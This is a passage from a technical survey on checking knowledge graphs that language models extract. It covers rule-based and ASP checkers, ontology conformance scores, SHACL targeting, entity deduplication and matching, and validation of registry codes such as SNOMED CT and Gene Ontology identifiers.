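Tests for missing entities and wrong endpoint classes can also be written as logical statements. Tran, Le and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction*, used answer-set programming (ASP), in which a developer states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them. GPT-4o first extracts entities and relationships from a sentence as JSON. A program then rewrites each item as a fact, for example that "Ida Berg" is a Person or that `founded` joins "Ida Berg" to "Halden Labs". The developer can add specifications of which classes each relationship type may join. In plain words, the solver applies these rules:

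```
false_declaration(r)  if  the source or target of r is not on the entity list
has_declaration(t)    if  there is a specification for relationship type t
ok_type(r)            if  both ends of r are on the entity list, and
                          their classes match a specification for its type,
                          or its type has no specification
```

The program deletes a relationship if `false_declaration` holds for it or `ok_type` does not. Since `ok_type` requires both entities to be on the list, `false_declaration` doesn't affect which relationships are deleted, but it records the reason. A relationship type without a specification passes as long as both entities exist, so developers can start with no specifications and add them over time. The program has no "unknown" verdict, so if `founded` had a specification, it would keep r1 but delete r2, even though r2 is true, because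 Startup isn't in any specification.

The specifications list permitted pairs of classes, which is stricter than a separate domain and range. For `part-of` in scientific abstracts, Tran and colleagues permit ten pairs. A task can be part of a method, for example, but not the reverse. All six classes appear on both sides of the pairs, so a separate domain and range would permit all 36 combinations.

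The experiment compared GPT-4o with and without the checker on three standard datasets, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data. The numbers are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Right, no checker | Wrong, no checker | Right, with checker | Wrong, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CoNLL04) | 262 | 224 | 264 | 203 |
| Scientific abstracts (SciERC) | 244 | 713 | 339 | 482 |
| Drug side effects (ADE) | 571 | 112 | 579 | 105 |

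The largest change was in the scientific abstracts, where the number of wrong relationships fell by about a third, but 59% of the remaining relationships were still wrong. Their entities were on the list and their classes fitted, but the text did not support the relationship, or at least the reference answers did not contain it. The drug data has only one relationship type and no specifications, so the checker had little to check against.

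The comparison probably overstates what the checker did. The number of correct relationships also rose on all three datasets, which a program that only deletes cannot cause. For the scientific abstracts, the correct and missed relationships add up to 883 without the checker and 953 with it, though both totals should equal the number in the reference. Some of the improvement must come from a difference between the runs or in the scoring. The published scoring rules also count a relationship as missed only if the model never produced it, so a correct relationship that the checker deleted would count as neither correct nor missed, which hides the checker's false alarms.

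Speed was no obstacle. The solver needed about 10 milliseconds for all the predictions on a dataset.

### Early checks on planning domains

Robotics researchers used similar checks a year earlier in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024). They asked GPT-4 to describe tasks such as changing a tyre in a form that planning software can use. The description lists types of object, predicates (statements such as "the wheel is on the hub") and actions, each with parameters, conditions and effects. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

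A predicate resembles a relationship type, and the parameters it connects resemble endpoints. Most of the 15 checks therefore have a counterpart in knowledge graphs. The table shows four of these checks and each one's share of all the errors found.

| Error in the planning domain | Counterpart in a knowledge graph | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter has the wrong type for the predicate | Wrong endpoint class | 37.25% |
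| Parameter is not on the action's list | Dangling endpoint | 26.27% |
| Predicate is not defined | Undefined relationship type | 1.59% |
| Type is missing or not defined | Undefined class | 0.82% |

Another 14.62% of the errors were in a mixed category that includes some undefined types, so the last figure is too low. Still, GPT-4 seems to have misused declared names more often than it invented new ones. Dang and colleagues found a clearer pattern in Schema.org. Of the 307 structural errors in GPT-4's output, 3 were undefined classes and 268 were properties that the class does not have. The prompt named the main class and listed its properties, which made undefined classes less likely. Checking class names takes little work, but checking the rules on how names combine will usually catch more errors.

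Smirnov and colleagues sent the errors back to GPT-4 for correction and repeated the checks for up to 15 rounds. The tyre task was the hardest, with 92 to 162 errors in the first version across five runs. Four of the five runs eventually had no errors left, but the planner found a way to the goal in only one. At least three domains therefore passed every consistency check even though the planner found no plan for changing the tyre.

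### Ontology conformance

Researchers often combine the results of such checks into a single percentage. Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Text2KGBench*, introduced a measure called ontology conformance for models that extract relationships from sentences. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, write it as a formula:

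OC(T) = |{(s, p, o) ∈ T : p ∈ R}| / |T|

T is the set of extracted relationships and R is the list of permitted relationship types. OC is the share of relationships in T whose type is in R. The remaining share, 1 − OC, is called relation hallucination, although it includes relationships that the text supports.

The measure does not check the endpoints. The Norvik output scores 3/3 because `acquired`, `founded` and `makes` are all permitted, and it would score the same with every source and target swapped. In Text2KGBench, a model extracted that the film *Aparajito* received the award "Venice Film Festival". The item conforms because the relationship type is on the list, but a festival is not an award. A rule on endpoint classes could catch this error if the output gave each entity a class, but this format does not.

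In 2023, two small open models, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B, extracted facts poorly despite high conformance. Their average conformance was between 0.83 and 0.93, but their F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted facts that are right with the share of reference facts found, were only 0.22 to 0.38. Conformance was also a poor guide to extraction quality across subject areas. Vicuna conformed more often on music than on sport (0.94 compared with 0.85), but its F1 score was lower on music (0.32 compared with 0.52).

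Wesslund and colleagues used conformance because they had no reference answers for annual reports. They used Volvo's 2024 report and the first 25% of a report from Elekta, a medical technology company. They compared an ontology that people made from the Volvo report with ontologies that a model made separately for each report.

| Report | Extraction model | Hand-made ontology | Model-made ontology |
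|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Volvo | Llama 4 Maverick | 92.7% | 100% |
| Elekta | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Elekta | Llama 4 Maverick | 89.4% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made an ontology by starting with an empty list and reading the report five sentences at a time. For each passage, it proposed classes and relationship types missing from the list. The extraction model then read the same passages with the finished list.

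The perfect scores are weak evidence of quality because each list came from the text it was later used on. Gemini could add a new relationship type whenever a passage seemed to need one. A developer could even copy every relationship type from the model's output into the ontology, and conformance would then be 100% whatever the output contained. Wesslund and colleagues did not go that far, since each list was complete before extraction began and Llama did not help make it. The scores do show that Llama kept to these lists better than to the hand-made one. Wesslund and colleagues suggest that a shorter list with less overlap is easier to follow, which is plausible.

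A score of 100% does not show that the extracted facts were more complete or more useful. The study did not measure how many facts the models missed, and a model that extracted a single conforming relationship from a whole report would also score 100%. Wesslund and colleagues acknowledge that the model-made ontologies may fit the phrasing of their own documents too closely. Making a separate ontology for each company also makes companies harder to compare. If one ontology has `has_value` and another has `amounts_to`, a user cannot compare the two companies with one query. The 89.4% for Elekta is more informative because the hand-made ontology was tested on a report it was not made from.

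### Closed-world and open-world readings

The result of a check also depends on how it treats missing information. For example, suppose every company must have a founder, but the Norvik output gives none for Norvik. On a closed-world reading, anything missing from the data is false, so Norvik has no founder and breaks the rule. On an open-world reading, missing information is unknown, so the rule implies that Norvik has a founder whom the data does not name, and there is no violation.

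Validators generally use the closed-world reading. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a common language for writing ontologies, uses the open-world reading, which suits data combined from many incomplete sources. The same rule can therefore flag an item in one system and add a fact in another. If `founded` must point to a Company, a closed-world validator flags r2 because e2 is not listed as one. An open-world reasoner infers that e2 is a Company as well as a Startup. It would also infer that the H2 sensor is a Company if r2 pointed there by mistake, unless the ontology also had a rule that nothing can be both a Product and a Company.

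*Transforming Shape Schemas with Composable Property-Graph Queries (Extended Version)* (2026) describes SHACL validation with two further assumptions, that different names refer to different things and that nothing exists except what the graph contains. Under the first assumption, e2 and e4 count as two companies, so a duplicate can distort link counts. A rule that every company needs a founder would flag e4, even though the output includes the founder of Halden Labs.

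When data is incomplete, a closed-world check can correctly report a missing property even though no recorded value is wrong. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a graph of the mathematical literature built from an existing database. A structural check found 61,380 missing properties, all but three of them authors. The researchers inspected these cases and found that the source records lacked the information. The conversion had worked correctly, and a model that filled the gaps to pass the check would have made the graph worse.

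A missing property in model output can also be the model's error. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system that builds graphs from reports on cyberattacks, finds that missing required properties are its most common violation because models often omit them. For example, a malware record may lack the required hash algorithm, which analysts need to match it to other records. Validation alone cannot show whether the model left out the algorithm or the report never mentioned it.

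### Why a SHACL shape can skip an entity

A SHACL rule, called a shape, has a target, which selects the entities to check, and a constraint, which those entities must satisfy. If the target is a class, the shape checks all instances of that class (W3C, 2025). In the Norvik output, a shape for Company checks e1 and e4. It doesn't check e2, which is a Startup, unless the ontology makes Startup a subclass of Company.

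An undefined class therefore exempts an entity from the rules for the class it should have had. Suppose the shape requires every company to have a name, and e2 has none. If e2 were a Company, the validator would flag it. But e2 is a Startup, which no shape targets, so the validation report omits it. A report without violations can mean that all entities are correct or that some were not checked.

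The two-pass lookup closes this gap because it tests the class of every entity before any shape selects its targets. Shapes can also target whatever a given relationship points to. A shape on the targets of `founded` would reach e2 through r2 and could require it to be a Company, but this approach would miss an entity that has no relationships.

Alternatively, the validator can draw inferences from the ontology before checking the shapes. If the ontology states that anything a person founded is a company, e2 becomes an instance of Company and the shape applies to it. *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (2025) gives a method for combining an ontology and a set of shapes into new shapes, so that the validator doesn't need to reason about the ontology each time. For the family of ontologies in the paper, the running time still grows at most polynomially with the amount of data.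 However, if r2 is wrong, the validator checks e2 against the wrong rules.

### False alarms from names and narrow lists

A lookup compares names, so it flags a correct relationship if the model gives it a name that isn't on the list. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names Walt Disney as a co-director of *The Gallopin' Gaucho*. The model linked the film to Disney with `directed`, but the ontology uses `director`, so the relationship counted as an error. *LEC-KG* attributes relationship types outside the permitted list to this kind of paraphrase. It prompts a model to choose the closest permitted type and discards the relationship if none fits.

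Spelling causes similar problems. In the study by Dang and colleagues, people who wrote Schema.org descriptions by hand often made typing errors, such as `AggregateRating` for the property `aggregateRating`. The structural check removed 14.3% of the statements people had written, compared with 12.3% of GPT-4's. The meaning of a miscapitalised property is usually clear, so a statement removed for this error may still have been correct. Passing the check was also weak evidence that a statement was correct, since later content checks removed 1,500 of the 4,613 GPT-4 statements that remained.

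Other false alarms occur because the list does not allow a true fact. Wesslund and colleagues describe a sentence in which investing activities largely drove a company's net cash. A model that extracts `driven_by` has read the sentence correctly, but the formula counts the relationship as a hallucination if the list contains only `reports_metric` and `has_value`. On one web page that Dang and colleagues used, a car had an automatic transmission. A model included this fact in its description, but the validator rejected it because the car had the class Product, and products in general have no transmission.

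Developers can reduce these false alarms by ignoring differences in capitalisation and punctuation and by keeping a table of accepted synonyms. Names that the validator repeatedly rejects may belong in the table. Matching by similar spelling is riskier, because `acquired` and `acquired_by` differ by only a few letters but have opposite directions. If the validator replaced one with the other and left the endpoints in place, it would turn a true acquisition into a false one that passes every check. For the film, replacing `directed` with `director` works only because the model put the film first, as the ontology requires. If Disney had come first, the rule on endpoint classes would catch the reversal, but it would miss a reversal between two companies because both endpoints have the same class.

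## Duplicated entities and relationships

The lookups described so far assume that every entity has one identifier and every fact appears once. Duplicates break this assumption in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Can a program decide it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated key | e2 has the field `class` twice | Yes, while it parses the JSON |
| Shared identifier | Halden Labs and Ida Berg are both e2 | Yes |
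| Repeated relationship | "Ida Berg founded Halden Labs" appears twice | Yes, once the developer has chosen which fields must match |
| One thing under two identifiers | Halden Labs is e2, Halden Laboratories is e4 | No |

Whether Halden Labs and Halden Laboratories are one company is a question about the world. A program can only estimate the answer.

### Repeated keys

Parsers handle repeated keys differently. *JSON Lesson* (2013) cites the rule in ECMAScript, the standard behind JavaScript, that a later value overwrites an earlier one. The database MySQL kept the first value and discarded the rest when Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, asked its developers to change this. If e2's class key appears twice, first with the undefined class Startup and then with Company, a program that keeps the last value finds no error, while one that keeps the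 first flags an undefined class.

The parser should check for duplicate keys in a JSON object, because most validators run after parsing, when one of the two values is already gone. Python's standard JSON parser, for example, can pass all the key-value pairs in an object to a developer's function before it discards any.

### Exact matching

To find shared identifiers and repeated relationships, a program builds a key from the fields that must not repeat and looks it up in a table:

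```
seen = empty table
for each relationship r:
    key = (r.type, r.source, r.target, r.year)
    if key is in seen:   flag r, "repeats", seen[key]
    otherwise:           seen[key] = r.id
```

The table uses a hash function, which turns each key into a number that determines where to store it. Equal keys always produce the same number, so the program looks in one place instead of searching the whole list. (Different keys occasionally produce the same number too, so the table also compares the keys themselves.)

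The program can use the identifier as the key for finding duplicate entities, but the developer has to decide which fields form the key for relationships. Norvik could buy Halden Labs, sell it and buy it again, so a key without the year would wrongly flag the second purchase as a duplicate. A key with the year would miss a duplicate in which the model left the year out. For a type such as `partner_of`, where direction has no meaning, the program should sort the two endpoints before building the key so that reversed copies match.

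Exact matching also misses duplicates whose text differs only trivially. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) had a small Llama model list the conditions of logic problems. Their program removes bullets, stray spaces and trailing punctuation, and merges duplicate conditions.

Giannouris and Ananiadou list repeated relationships as a separate category of diagram error. GPT-4o repeated some relationships when it drew eight small class diagrams from a single prompt, but none when the work was split across several model calls.

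### Approximate matching

Models often give one thing several names. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, show a graph with separate entities for "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". They attribute such duplicates to models' difficulty keeping track of earlier entities over a long context. Parallel processing also causes duplicates. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, point out that if a system processes "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, it can't match one to the other because neither is in the graph yet.

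A program can search for these duplicates in four steps:

1. Normalise the names, for example by removing capitals and punctuation.
2. Group entities that might match.
3. Score the similarity of each pair within a group.
4. Merge or flag the pairs that score above a threshold.

Comparing entities only within groups reduces the number of comparisons. Splitting a thousand entities into ten groups of a hundred cuts the number of pairs from 499,500 to 49,500. Zheng and colleagues compared grouping by class, by the meaning of the description and by shared neighbours, and found that grouping by class worked best. In the Norvik output, however, grouping by class would miss the duplicate, because e2 is a Startup and e4 is a Company, so the program would never compare them. A developer can avoid this by correcting undefined classes first, or by grouping by something else, such as the first word of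 the name.

A common similarity measure is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Health Samurai's *MDMbox Docs* give the example of "Jonathan" and "Jonatan", whose distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer name gives a score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer name

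Inserting the eight letters "oratorie" before the final "s" turns "halden labs" into "halden laboratories". The longer string has 19 characters, including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 8/19 = 0.58.

Suppose a longer document also mentions Halden Lab, which is the same company, and two unrelated companies, Holden Labs and Halden Chemicals. Their scores against "halden labs" are:

| Name | Same company? | Distance | Similarity |
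|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Lab | Yes | 1 | 0.91 |
| Holden Labs | No | 1 | 0.91 |
| Halden Laboratories | Yes | 8 | 0.58 |
| Halden Chemicals | No | 7 | 0.56 |

Lowering the threshold finds more duplicates but also causes false merges, in which the program joins two different things:

| Threshold | Missed duplicates | False merges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | – | 0/2 |
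| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.57 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 2/4 | 2/2 |

Precision is the share of merged pairs that match, and recall is the share of matching pairs that the program merges. No threshold gets all four names right, because Halden Lab and Holden Labs have the same score.

Better normalisation helps more than a better threshold here. If the program replaces "lab" and "labs" with "laboratories" before scoring, both true duplicates score 1, Holden Labs scores 0.95 (1 − 1/19) and Halden Chemicals scores lower. Any threshold between 0.95 and 1 then separates the true duplicates from the other two names.

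Merging in chains can cause further errors. At a threshold of 0.9, "Halden Lab" matches "Halden Labs", which matches "Holden Labs". A program that merges all connected names also merges "Halden Lab" with "Holden Labs", although that pair scores only 0.82.

Comparing spelling also doesn't help match abbreviations to their full forms. In *An Agentic Hybrid Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approach to Knowledge Graph Generation* (2026), one pair to merge is "Web PM" and "Web Project Management", which are 16 edits apart. The system therefore also selects pairs of categories that share members, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

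### Different people with the same name

No threshold on name similarity can separate two people who have the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name but have different national ID numbers, fathers' names and home cities. A rule-based matcher that the sanctions database OpenSanctions had used in production still scored the pair at 0.98, close to the maximum.

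A false merge of this kind is usually worse than a missed duplicate, because it attributes each man's address and record to the other and so adds false statements to data that may have had none. A missed duplicate splits the facts about one man between two entries without making any of them false.

### Fellegi–Sunter match weights

The Fellegi–Sunter model, published in 1969, combines evidence from several fields. For each field, m is the probability that the field agrees when two records describe the same thing, and u is the probability that it agrees when they describe different things. MoJ Analytical Services, part of the UK's Ministry of Justice, gives two examples of u. Two random people have the same sex about half the time, but the same date of birth only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement on date of birth is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on sex.

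The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives the weights as:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

weight if the field differs = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

The total match weight M also includes λ, the probability that two records drawn at random match:

M = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + the sum of the field weights

Each additional point doubles the odds of a match. With invented but plausible values, the weights for two records of people with a fairly common name are:

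| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.002 | +8.8 | −3.3 |
| Father's name | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| National ID number | 0.98 | 0.00001 | +16.6 | −5.6 |

If λ is 0.001, the starting weight is −10.0. Agreement on the name raises it to −1.2, which corresponds to a 31% probability of a match. For the two men in Pakistan, the other two fields differ, so the total falls to −10.0 + 8.8 − 3.3 − 5.6 = −10.1. The odds of a match are about 1 to 1,100.

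The model assumes that fields are independent of one another, given whether the records match. City and postcode are not independent, so adding both weights counts much of the same evidence twice. Arizona's software classifies each pair as a match, a non-match or a possible match, so that a person can review the uncertain pairs.

Extracted entities often have only a name and a class, which gives the model little evidence for identifying duplicates. Relationships can provide more, since two entries with the same founder and products probably refer to the same company. They don't help in the Norvik output, because e2 and e4 share no neighbours.

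### Duplicates in graphs built by models

*CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) builds graphs from US court cases about human smuggling. Its baseline, GraphRAG, uses a language model to extract entities from short passages, then merges those with exactly the same name and class. Court documents may call one man by his full name, his surname, "the defendant" and "the driver", so exact matching leaves many duplicates. CORE-KG first has a model replace these expressions with a single name, which is called coreference resolution.

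A follow-up, *Inside CORE-KG* (2025), measured the effect of each part of CORE-KG on 20 cases. On average, 30.53% of the entities in the baseline graphs were duplicates. Better extraction prompts reduced this to 26.01%, and coreference resolution reduced it further to 20.28%.

These rates depend on how researchers find the duplicates they count. *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025), a later study of the same kind of documents, started from names that were at least 75% similar and then clustered them. A search based on spelling is likely to miss the duplicate when a man is listed once by name and once as "the driver", so rates based on it may be too low.

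Hu and colleagues checked both merges and separations by hand. They built a graph of 1.6 million entities from the knowledge of GPT-5.1, without source documents. For each new name, a smaller model saw the fact it came from and descriptions of the five most similar entities, and chose a match, "none of the above" or "unsure". The researchers then checked 100 cases of each kind:

| Case | Correct |
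|---|---|
| Merged, same name | 98 |
| Merged, different names | 91 |
| Kept apart, same name | 100 |
| Random entity, no duplicate among the 20 most similar names | 95 |

The system correctly kept 309 entities named "Faculty of Law" apart, one for each university. Its most common error, at 9%, was wrongly merging different names. The figure of 95 is probably slightly too high, because a duplicate with a very different name would not be among the 20 that the researchers inspected.

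Duplicates can badly distort simple counts. A version of the graph that treated every distinct name as a separate entity had 365 eurozone members, while the version that merged duplicates had 30. The true number was 21. The merged count was still too high partly because of confusion between countries and their governments.

Zheng and colleagues set their method to remove 40% of the entities from their graphs, so that figure does not measure how many were duplicates. A judge model preferred answers based on the smaller graphs in 15 of 16 overall comparisons, with one tie, though the margins were often narrow. On two of the four datasets, removing as many as 70% of the entities did no harm. This shows that answers can stay good despite many false merges, so good answers are weak evidence that the merges were correct.

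### Language models as matchers

Language models can also decide whether two records match. Smith and colleagues tested this on samples from a set of 755,540 pairs of records. The records came from sanctions lists and similar sources, and analysts had labelled most of the pairs.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, with four examples | 98.8% | 98.8% |
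| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% |

The rule-based matcher had a low threshold because OpenSanctions preferred extra review work to missed matches. The models mostly missed matches between alphabets, such as Latin and Cyrillic, or rejected pairs over a small typing error in a date or number. The prompt included an instruction to look for conflicts, which probably encouraged these rejections.

All of these scores are somewhat inflated. Matching pairs make up 76.9% of the data, so a program that always answered "match" would have a precision of 76.9%. In addition, a third of the pairs are relationship records that the database merged automatically after merging the people or companies they belong to, and all of these count as matches.

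On simpler data, a language model may do no better than a simple rule. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a model with a one-line rule on 2,194 pairs of product listings. The rule divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two listings, a measure called Jaccard similarity, and accepted pairs above 0.2 as matches. It had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 91.0%, compared with 99.9% and 90.2% for the model. Adding examples and advice about product codes to the prompt lowered the model's recall to 84.6%. The rule and the model shared only 41 errors, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

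Tests on separate pairs also miss a problem that appears when a graph grows. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models a group of records from one French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. The records gave a name, city and postcode, and official company numbers provided the right answers. The researchers varied only the size of the group, keeping the new record the same.

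With one record in the group, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from similarly named companies. With 16 records, it wrongly accepted 24.5%, and its recall rose from 11% to 71%. All six open models the researchers tested changed in the same direction, but their ability to tell matches from non-matches improved only slightly. Enlarging the group therefore has mostly the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting a match.

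One false merge also makes the next more likely. The open model Qwen2.5-32B accepted 30.8% of further records from a particular wrong company when the four records already in the group were all correct, and 55.1% when one of the four came from that wrong company. Han and colleagues recommend using labelled data to choose a threshold that reaches the required precision. The false-match rate did not rise with group size on Czech and Bulgarian records with full addresses, where a single record was usually enough to identify the company.

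### Redirecting relationships after a merge

Merging two entities leaves one identifier, and every relationship that used the other must now point to the survivor. If a program merges e4 into e2 and simply deletes e4, r1 gets a dangling endpoint. Zheng and colleagues give a rule for redirection, which in simpler notation is:

T* = {(c(s), p, c(o)) : (s, p, o) ∈ T and c(s) ≠ c(o)}

T is the old set of relationships, each with a source s, a type p and a target o. The function c maps each old entity to the surviving one. The rule replaces s and o with c(s) and c(o), and drops any relationship that would then link an entity to itself.

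In the Norvik output, the source of r1 changes from e4 to e2. A search for the founder of either company in the 2021 deal now returns Ida Berg, although the acquisition is still recorded in the wrong direction.

The merge can also create new faults. If the model had written separately that Ida Berg founded e2 and e4, the two relationships would become duplicates. If only one had a year, or the years differed, the program would have to choose between them. The entities' fields can also conflict. Zheng and colleagues pick the surviving entity at random. If e4 survives, the merged company has the class Company and r2 passes the endpoint class check, but if e2 survives, the undefined class Startup remains.

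The program should flag a self-link before dropping it. Suppose the source had said that Halden Laboratories acquired Halden Labs. After a merge, the company would have acquired itself, which suggests that the merge wrongly combined two companies. Dropping the relationship, as the rule does, would delete this evidence. Other consistency rules can also expose false merges. Smith and Elliot, in *Improving record linkage via Occam's razor*, mention a pair of records that, if merged, would describe a six-year-old chief executive.

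For these reasons, the validator should run all its checks again after every round of merging. One merge can also justify another, since two products with similar names look more alike once their makers' duplicate entries have been merged. The merging always ends, because each merge removes an entity.

### Duplicates and hallucinations

Duplicates often result from inconsistent naming, as with Halden Laboratories, and may contain nothing invented. Sbodio and colleagues attribute them to inconsistent identifiers and use "hallucination" only for items without evidence in the text. Lian and colleagues use the term more loosely, listing their ban on repeated settings under "validation against hallucination", although a setting named twice may well be faulty.

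*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 relationships that a model had extracted for research reports and found that 0.65% had no basis in the evidence. The court-case graphs had duplicate rates of 20% to 30%. The documents and the items counted differ too much for a direct comparison, but if a "hallucination rate" included duplicates, most of the errors it counted could be naming faults.

The label also affects the correction. A developer who treats e4 as a hallucination will delete it, and the acquisition will lose one of its endpoints. Merging e4 into e2 keeps the acquisition in the graph, so someone can still compare it with the text and notice that it is reversed.

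## Checks against registries and source text

The checks described so far use only the output and its rules, so they would miss an invented company such as Halden Chemicals. To catch it, a program must compare the output with either the source text or a registry, which is an official list of, for example, companies, laws or medical terms. A test of whether an extracted item can be found in the source text is called a grounding check.

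### Six tests for a code

Most registries give each entry a code. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms for health records, uses numbers, such as 46621007 for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. According to SNOMED's *SCTID representation*, a concept's meaning can't be inferred from its digits. A person reviewing a record can therefore easily miss a wrong code.

A SNOMED code has a structure that a program can test. The last digit is a check digit, and the two digits before it show the type of entry, with 00 for a concept. The lowest concept code that SNOMED permits is 100005, made up of the item number 100, the type 00 and the check digit 5.

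The Verhoeff algorithm determines the check digit. It replaces each digit with another that depends on its position, then combines the results with an operation in which order matters. Changing any single digit, or swapping two different neighbouring digits, always makes the check fail. According to SNOMED's *Check-digit*, the check digit is meant to detect typing and copying errors. It also catches most invented codes, although a string of random digits has a one in ten chance of passing.

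The table lists the tests from simplest to most demanding. Codes that begin with GO come from the Gene Ontology, a registry of what genes and proteins do.

| Test | What the program needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A pattern | A SNOMED CT code with a hyphen |
| Check digit | A formula | 100006 |
| Existence | The registry | GO:9999999 |
| Active status | The current version of the registry | A code that the publisher has withdrawn |
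| Permitted type | The registry's hierarchy | A molecular function where the field requires a biological process |
| Label | The registry's official names | GO:0005515 with the label "DNA binding" |

### Why a code needs its label

Checking that a code exists doesn't catch a real code used for the wrong thing. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, a guide to a validator for ontology terms, therefore recommends asking the model for both the code and its official name. In one of the guide's examples, a model describes a gene with the code GO:0005515 and the label "DNA binding". The code exists, but its official name is "protein binding", so the validator reports a mismatch. The report doesn't show whether the code or the label is wrong.

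The method works because the model has to recall two facts that agree, and models have been much worse at recalling codes than names. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 the official names of 18,988 symptoms and other abnormalities and asked for their codes. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama got 9.3%. On the same task for 4,023 parts of the cell, they got 17.8% and 16.7%. Success depended mainly on how often people had used a term or its code in databases and papers. Among terms that no database had linked to a disease or protein, under 1% of the codes were right. A wrong code may belong to another term, and then the error can be found only by comparing the code with the label.

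AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* applies the same idea to other registries. A model can give a paper's title along with its number in the PubMed database, or a chemical's name along with its code. The method also suits everyday codes such as LinkML's example, CHE, which stands for Switzerland in the standard list of countries but could be mistaken for a currency.

In the Norvik example, the output could give each company's number in a national register as well as its name. If e2 and e4 had the same number and the register listed it under Halden Labs, the program could identify the duplicate without comparing spellings.

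Neither guide reports how many errors the method catches, and it will miss some. If a model misreads "DNA binding" in a paper as protein binding and returns the correct code and label for protein binding, the output will pass because the code and label match each other, even though they don't match the paper.

Checking labels also causes false alarms, because models often use ordinary phrasing. In *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) had models from the GPT-4 family list symptoms of diseases, then looked up each symptom in a registry. Only 40% to 64% matched a registry term or synonym exactly, mostly because the models didn't use clinical terms. A second method retrieved the 30 registry terms closest in meaning to each symptom and had seven models vote on the best match. It matched all 10,000 symptoms, but fewer than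 four of the seven models agreed on the match for 23% of them.

The measured error rate fell from roughly half to zero because the matching became looser, while the symptoms stayed the same. A search for the closest term will find one for almost any input, including an invented symptom, so the second result does not support Hamed and Rocha's description of it as reducing hallucination to zero.

### Medical codes from three frontier models

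*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models invent codes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to assign SNOMED CT codes to the medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The study used 272 summaries, 68 of them for testing.

Each model worked in four settings. In the first, it received the exact phrases to code, so it could not overlook any. In the second, it had to find the phrases itself and give the positions of their first and last characters. In the third, it gave each phrase and a number showing which occurrence was meant, instead of character positions, which models often miscount. In the fourth, the model found the phrases, a search program retrieved the five concepts with the most similar names for each phrase, and the model chose among them.

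The results for the first setting were:

| Model | Codes that do not exist | Right, among codes that exist | Right, among all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 34.8% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 52.4% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 48.1% | 38.8% |

A code can be right only if it exists, so the last column follows from the other two:

share right = (1 − share that do not exist) × share right among those that exist

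For Claude Opus 4.6, 86.4% of codes exist and 52.4% of those are right, so 45.3% of all its codes are right. Out of 100 codes, about 14 do not exist, 41 exist but are wrong, and 45 are right. The existence test flags the 14 and none of the 45, so it raises no false alarms, but it catches only 14 of the 55 bad codes, or about 25%. The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Sonnet 4.5. The share of invented codes is also a poor way to rank the models, because GPT-5.2 invented fewer codes than Sonnet 4.5 but got fewer right.

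Looking up codes in the registry found few invented codes that a format test would have missed. When each distinct code is counted once, 34.5% of Opus 4.6's codes did not exist and 34.1% broke the format rules. Counting repeats would give lower shares, because the models repeated real codes more than invented ones. These results contradict the statement in the paper's conclusion that only about a third of the erroneous codes were malformed. In most settings, over 99% of the malformed codes had a wrong check digit. Random digits would pass the check one time in ten. The invented codes passed less often, perhaps because many are near copies of real ones, and the Verhoeff algorithm catches every single-digit change.

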